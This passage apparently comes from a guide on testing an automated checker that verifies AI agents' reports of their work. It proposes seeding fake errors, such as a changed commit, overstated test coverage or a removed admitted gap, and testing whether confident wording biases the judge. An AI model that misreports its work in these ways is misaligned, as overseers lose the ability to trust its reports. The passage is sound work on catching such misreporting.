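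Random samples contain few rare errors, so the team should also add some deliberately. It can change the commit in an accurate report, overstate what a test covered or remove an admitted gap. It should also include accurate reports of failed work, inputs with missing records and a project known to work. Such a project would have exposed the bug in *Who Verifies the Builder?* before the experiment, because so many tests failed on the reference solution.

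To test for the bias that Advani found, the team can write the same facts in a plain style and a confident one. The checker should give both versions the same verdict.

The team needs to repeat all of these tests when it changes the judge model, the agent or the harness. Even an unchanged checker can become less useful if the agents improve, because a smaller share of its flags will be right.
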